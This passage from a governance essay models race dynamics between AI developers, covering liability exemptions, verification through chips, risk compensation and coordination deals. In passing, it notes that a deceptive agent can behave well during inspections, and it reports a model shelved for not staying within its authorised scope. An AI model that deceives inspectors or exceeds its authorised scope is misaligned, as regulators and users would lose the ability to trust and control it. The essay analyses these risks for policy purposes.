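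The proposal also contains exemptions, called safe harbours, under which a developer faces only ordinary liability for negligence. One covers "passive" AI, which can do very little without direct human involvement. This exemption would give companies a financial reason to choose scientist AI over an agent, whether or not customers preferred it.

But scientist AI might not qualify. The exemption requires that a system stay passive even after modest modification, and Bengio and colleagues admit that a simple program could turn theirs into an agent. LawZero might have to rely on a different exemption, for AI whose developer can show that the expected harm is negligible. A well-aligned agent could qualify for that exemption too. In either case, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, to an agency or an approved auditor. Interpretability could supply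 some of the evidence.

Audits without penalties do less. Gan points out that the White House Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, but that is far above the 4.1% under a common rule on speed.

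### Shared evidence of danger

Evidence can change a rival's choice without a law or an agreement. A developer that comes to believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe expects to lose 4 by being fast, so it chooses safety even if its rival doesn't. If the evidence convinces only one of them, the other will still be fast.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slower pace, but Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. A rival can accept that an accident happened and still blame it on the other company's carelessness rather than on a danger common to all AI agents.

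Interpretability could provide such evidence by exposing deception, and alignment research provides it when a method fails on a model that seemed safe. If two rivals both trusted a scientist AI to predict honestly, they could ask it how likely their plans were to end in catastrophe, though a company that stood to lose billions would have a strong motive to distrust the answer.

When a developer publishes evidence of a dangerous behaviour, its rivals learn what to fear. When it publishes a score that measures general ability, as OpenAI has begun to do, a company in second place can also see how little it would have to cut corners to catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such information about who is ahead usually makes the race riskier. Yet companies may need these scores to check that the others are keeping a promise to slow down.

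### Agreements that rivals can check

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators had very few conditions, and it concerned access rather than speed. A company that commits to slowing down loses more if its rival cheats, so that commitment needs better verification.

How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat depends on how long the agreement is worth keeping. Suppose the two developers play the original game every month for a year, and an honest developer stays safe until it discovers that the other has been fast. Two honest developers get 60 each. A developer that cheats for three months gets 6 a month while cheating and 1 a month for the remaining nine, a total of 27. Cheating gets more than honesty only if it stays hidden for at least ten months, which would bring the total to 62. But if three months of cheating could win the race permanently, discovery in the fourth month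 would be too late.

Aguirre wants to verify agreements through the specialised chips used to train advanced AI. Each chip could carry a secret digital key and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. The regulator could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages, since no signal travels faster than light.

He proposes a limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model. He concedes that better methods would make the limit less effective, citing evidence that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. After three years at that rate, developers could stay within the limit and still match a model that now takes about 16 times as much computation to train, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

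A company or country that is behind may want something in return for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides would lose by breaking it. A government with a good scientist AI could, for example, offer medical discoveries to countries that agreed not to build superintelligent agents.

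Scientist AI might be easier to inspect than an agent, as Byrnes argued of oracles. Interpretability could narrow the difference if it became reliable enough to reveal an agent's goals. Aligning an agent does little by itself to help inspectors, because a deceptive agent can behave the same way during an inspection.

In Gan's model, a binding agreement works much better than one company's example. When one company adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. This is still better than the backfire claim's prediction that they would speed up. Gan warns that the rivals' response depends on how the market divides the prize, and that in other cases one company's restraint may not encourage others to hold back.

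### Defences and the temptation to speed up

Defences limit the damage from an agent that somebody else has built. OpenAI's report of the Brotli flaw is a small example, because the fix protects everyone who installs it against attackers of any kind. Aligned agents could find such flaws on a much larger scale, and Bengio hopes scientist AI will help people design stronger defences.

In the original game, halving the harm of a catastrophe from 20 to 10 helps both developers, who remain fast but end up with 3 each instead of 1. But if cheaper safe designs have already cut the advantage of speed to 1.5, both developers choose safety and get 5 each. Halving the harm then reduces what each loses by being fast from 2 to 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gains, so both speed up and end up with 3 each.

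A weaker defence would do even more damage in this case. If it reduced the harm by 30%, a developer that went fast would do itself 1.4 of harm, just less than the advantage it gained, so both would speed up and their payoffs would fall from 5 to 2.2. A defence that removed 95% of the harm would leave them with 4.8. So a partial defence can make things worse when fear of catastrophe was stopping developers from going fast, while a very strong one does little harm even if they all speed up.

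The same calculation applies to an alignment method that halves the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of it by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Seatbelts may encourage drivers to go a little faster, but they still save lives. AI companies also have to keep up with competitors, and they might use a safety breakthrough to release a more powerful model that is just as dangerous as the old one.

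A safety breakthrough can tempt companies to build more powerful AI only if they have been holding back. If they are already building the most powerful AI they can, the breakthrough just makes them safer. Careless companies may therefore gain more from a modest safety method than fairly cautious companies do. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement can raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

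*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, considers rival states that can each deploy the most powerful version of a technology, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. If rivals are avoiding the most powerful version because it is too risky, making it slightly safer may lead them to use it. The added risk from their use can reduce the safety gain, cancel it or outweigh it. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the danger. This point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, because they were less willing to hold back anyway.

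A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that risk compensation applied to AI, because the world wasn't holding back much and perhaps never would. That is harder to argue after autumn 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A method that corrected this fault would presumably have let OpenAI release the model, giving the public a more capable agent as well as a better-behaved one. Whether the total risk rose would depend on the model's other faults.

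Alignment work is most worrying when it only partly succeeds. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, calls this the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell while it is still unsafe.

Risk compensation affects some uses of scientist AI more than others. A scientist AI used as a guardrail could encourage a company to run an agent it would otherwise consider too dangerous, while one that only helps chemists does not. Interpretability work may hasten a model's release if it finds no problems, or stop the release if it finds alarming ones.

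### Who gets the work and what they do with it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that whether any technical advance in AI safety is good for humanity depends on who uses it. An AI that obeys its user can help someone build a dangerous AI. He added that progress in alignment almost always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, because companies immediately use more obedient models in their products and to write their own software. He didn't think this always made the world less safe, because if researchers delayed advanced AI while computing power kept growing, the eventual jump might be more sudden.

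He had no simple rule for choosing a safe field of research, but he advised researchers to work out who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. On this view, the objection that others will build it anyway applies to every technical project, though more strongly to some than to others. The same guardrail code may have very different effects depending on whether rivals install it or it stays in LawZero's laboratory.

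One reader replied that someone who fears uncontrolled AI much more than AI in the wrong hands could still see making AI more obedient as good on average, even if it sped up progress. This disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. A good alignment method helps almost no matter who uses it if most of the risk comes from AI that nobody controls, but it may be dangerous if most of the risk comes from a government or company that controls AI too well.

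In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, whose earlier proposal for tool AI started much of the debate about oracles, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single explosion could kill all the racers. Running too fast may set off a mine, but stopping may leave the lead to somebody less careful. He hoped that careful developers would together have enough power to stop the careless ones from deploying dangerous AI, or to prevent a catastrophe if they did.

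Karnofsky's proposals would influence rivals in most of the same ways. Careful developers would make AI safer, demonstrate the danger, arrange mergers or other deals to avoid racing, and help governments monitor dangerous projects. They would also deploy safe AI quickly to strengthen defences. He wanted them to publish safety methods widely but keep their models' weights secret, since a thief might be less careful than they are.

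Karnofsky worried about the outcome even if safety turned out to be fairly easy. If a safe system takes 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and there are enough developers, one of them may still refuse to make the extra effort. Making safety easier reduces the number of careless developers, but he thought governments might still have to stop the rest.

His argument gives careful developers a reason to stay near the front, but he admitted that a company deciding whether to deploy its AI will be biased towards thinking its own systems are the safest. Staying in front may also frighten other countries. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points out that winning the race would mean stopping everyone else from continuing, and that a nuclear-armed state might attack to prevent that. Defences that protect everyone avoid some of this problem, but a rival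 may not be able to tell them from weapons.

### What the models leave out

In the two-developer game, a developer gains from speed only by taking something from its rival. But faster AI might also bring cures and new products that make both developers richer. If each developer gained an extra 5 from its own speed, each would get 6 if both were fast and 5 if both were safe. Neither would then want a conditional commitment, however well inspectors could verify it.

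Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he strongly rejects the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some companies that cite their rivals would keep going even if those rivals stopped. These companies would not want an agreement to slow down unless a fine, evidence of danger or a better safe product changed their preferences.

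The payoffs also leave out everyone who doesn't own an AI company. In the game, each of the two developers loses 20 in a catastrophe, but the rest of the world would lose far more. The common rule Gan studied also ignores harm to others, since it maximises only the companies' joint benefit. Governments may therefore have good reason to slow development even when every company is happy with the pace.

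The developers also don't know the numbers they are supposed to compare. One may think the chance of catastrophe is 1% and another 50%, and neither can test its estimate by repeating the race. People within a company also want different things. Its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its investors want revenue, so personal liability or a staff resignation could change the company's decision even if its overall payoffs would not.

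Finally, people don't always choose as the simple game predicts. In that game, being fast is always better, so a rival's last move should make no difference. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies may behave differently because, unlike the participants, they answer to shareholders. If they behave similarly, one developer's restraint could encourage restraint in a rival that is level with it, and would be least likely to influence a rival that is behind.
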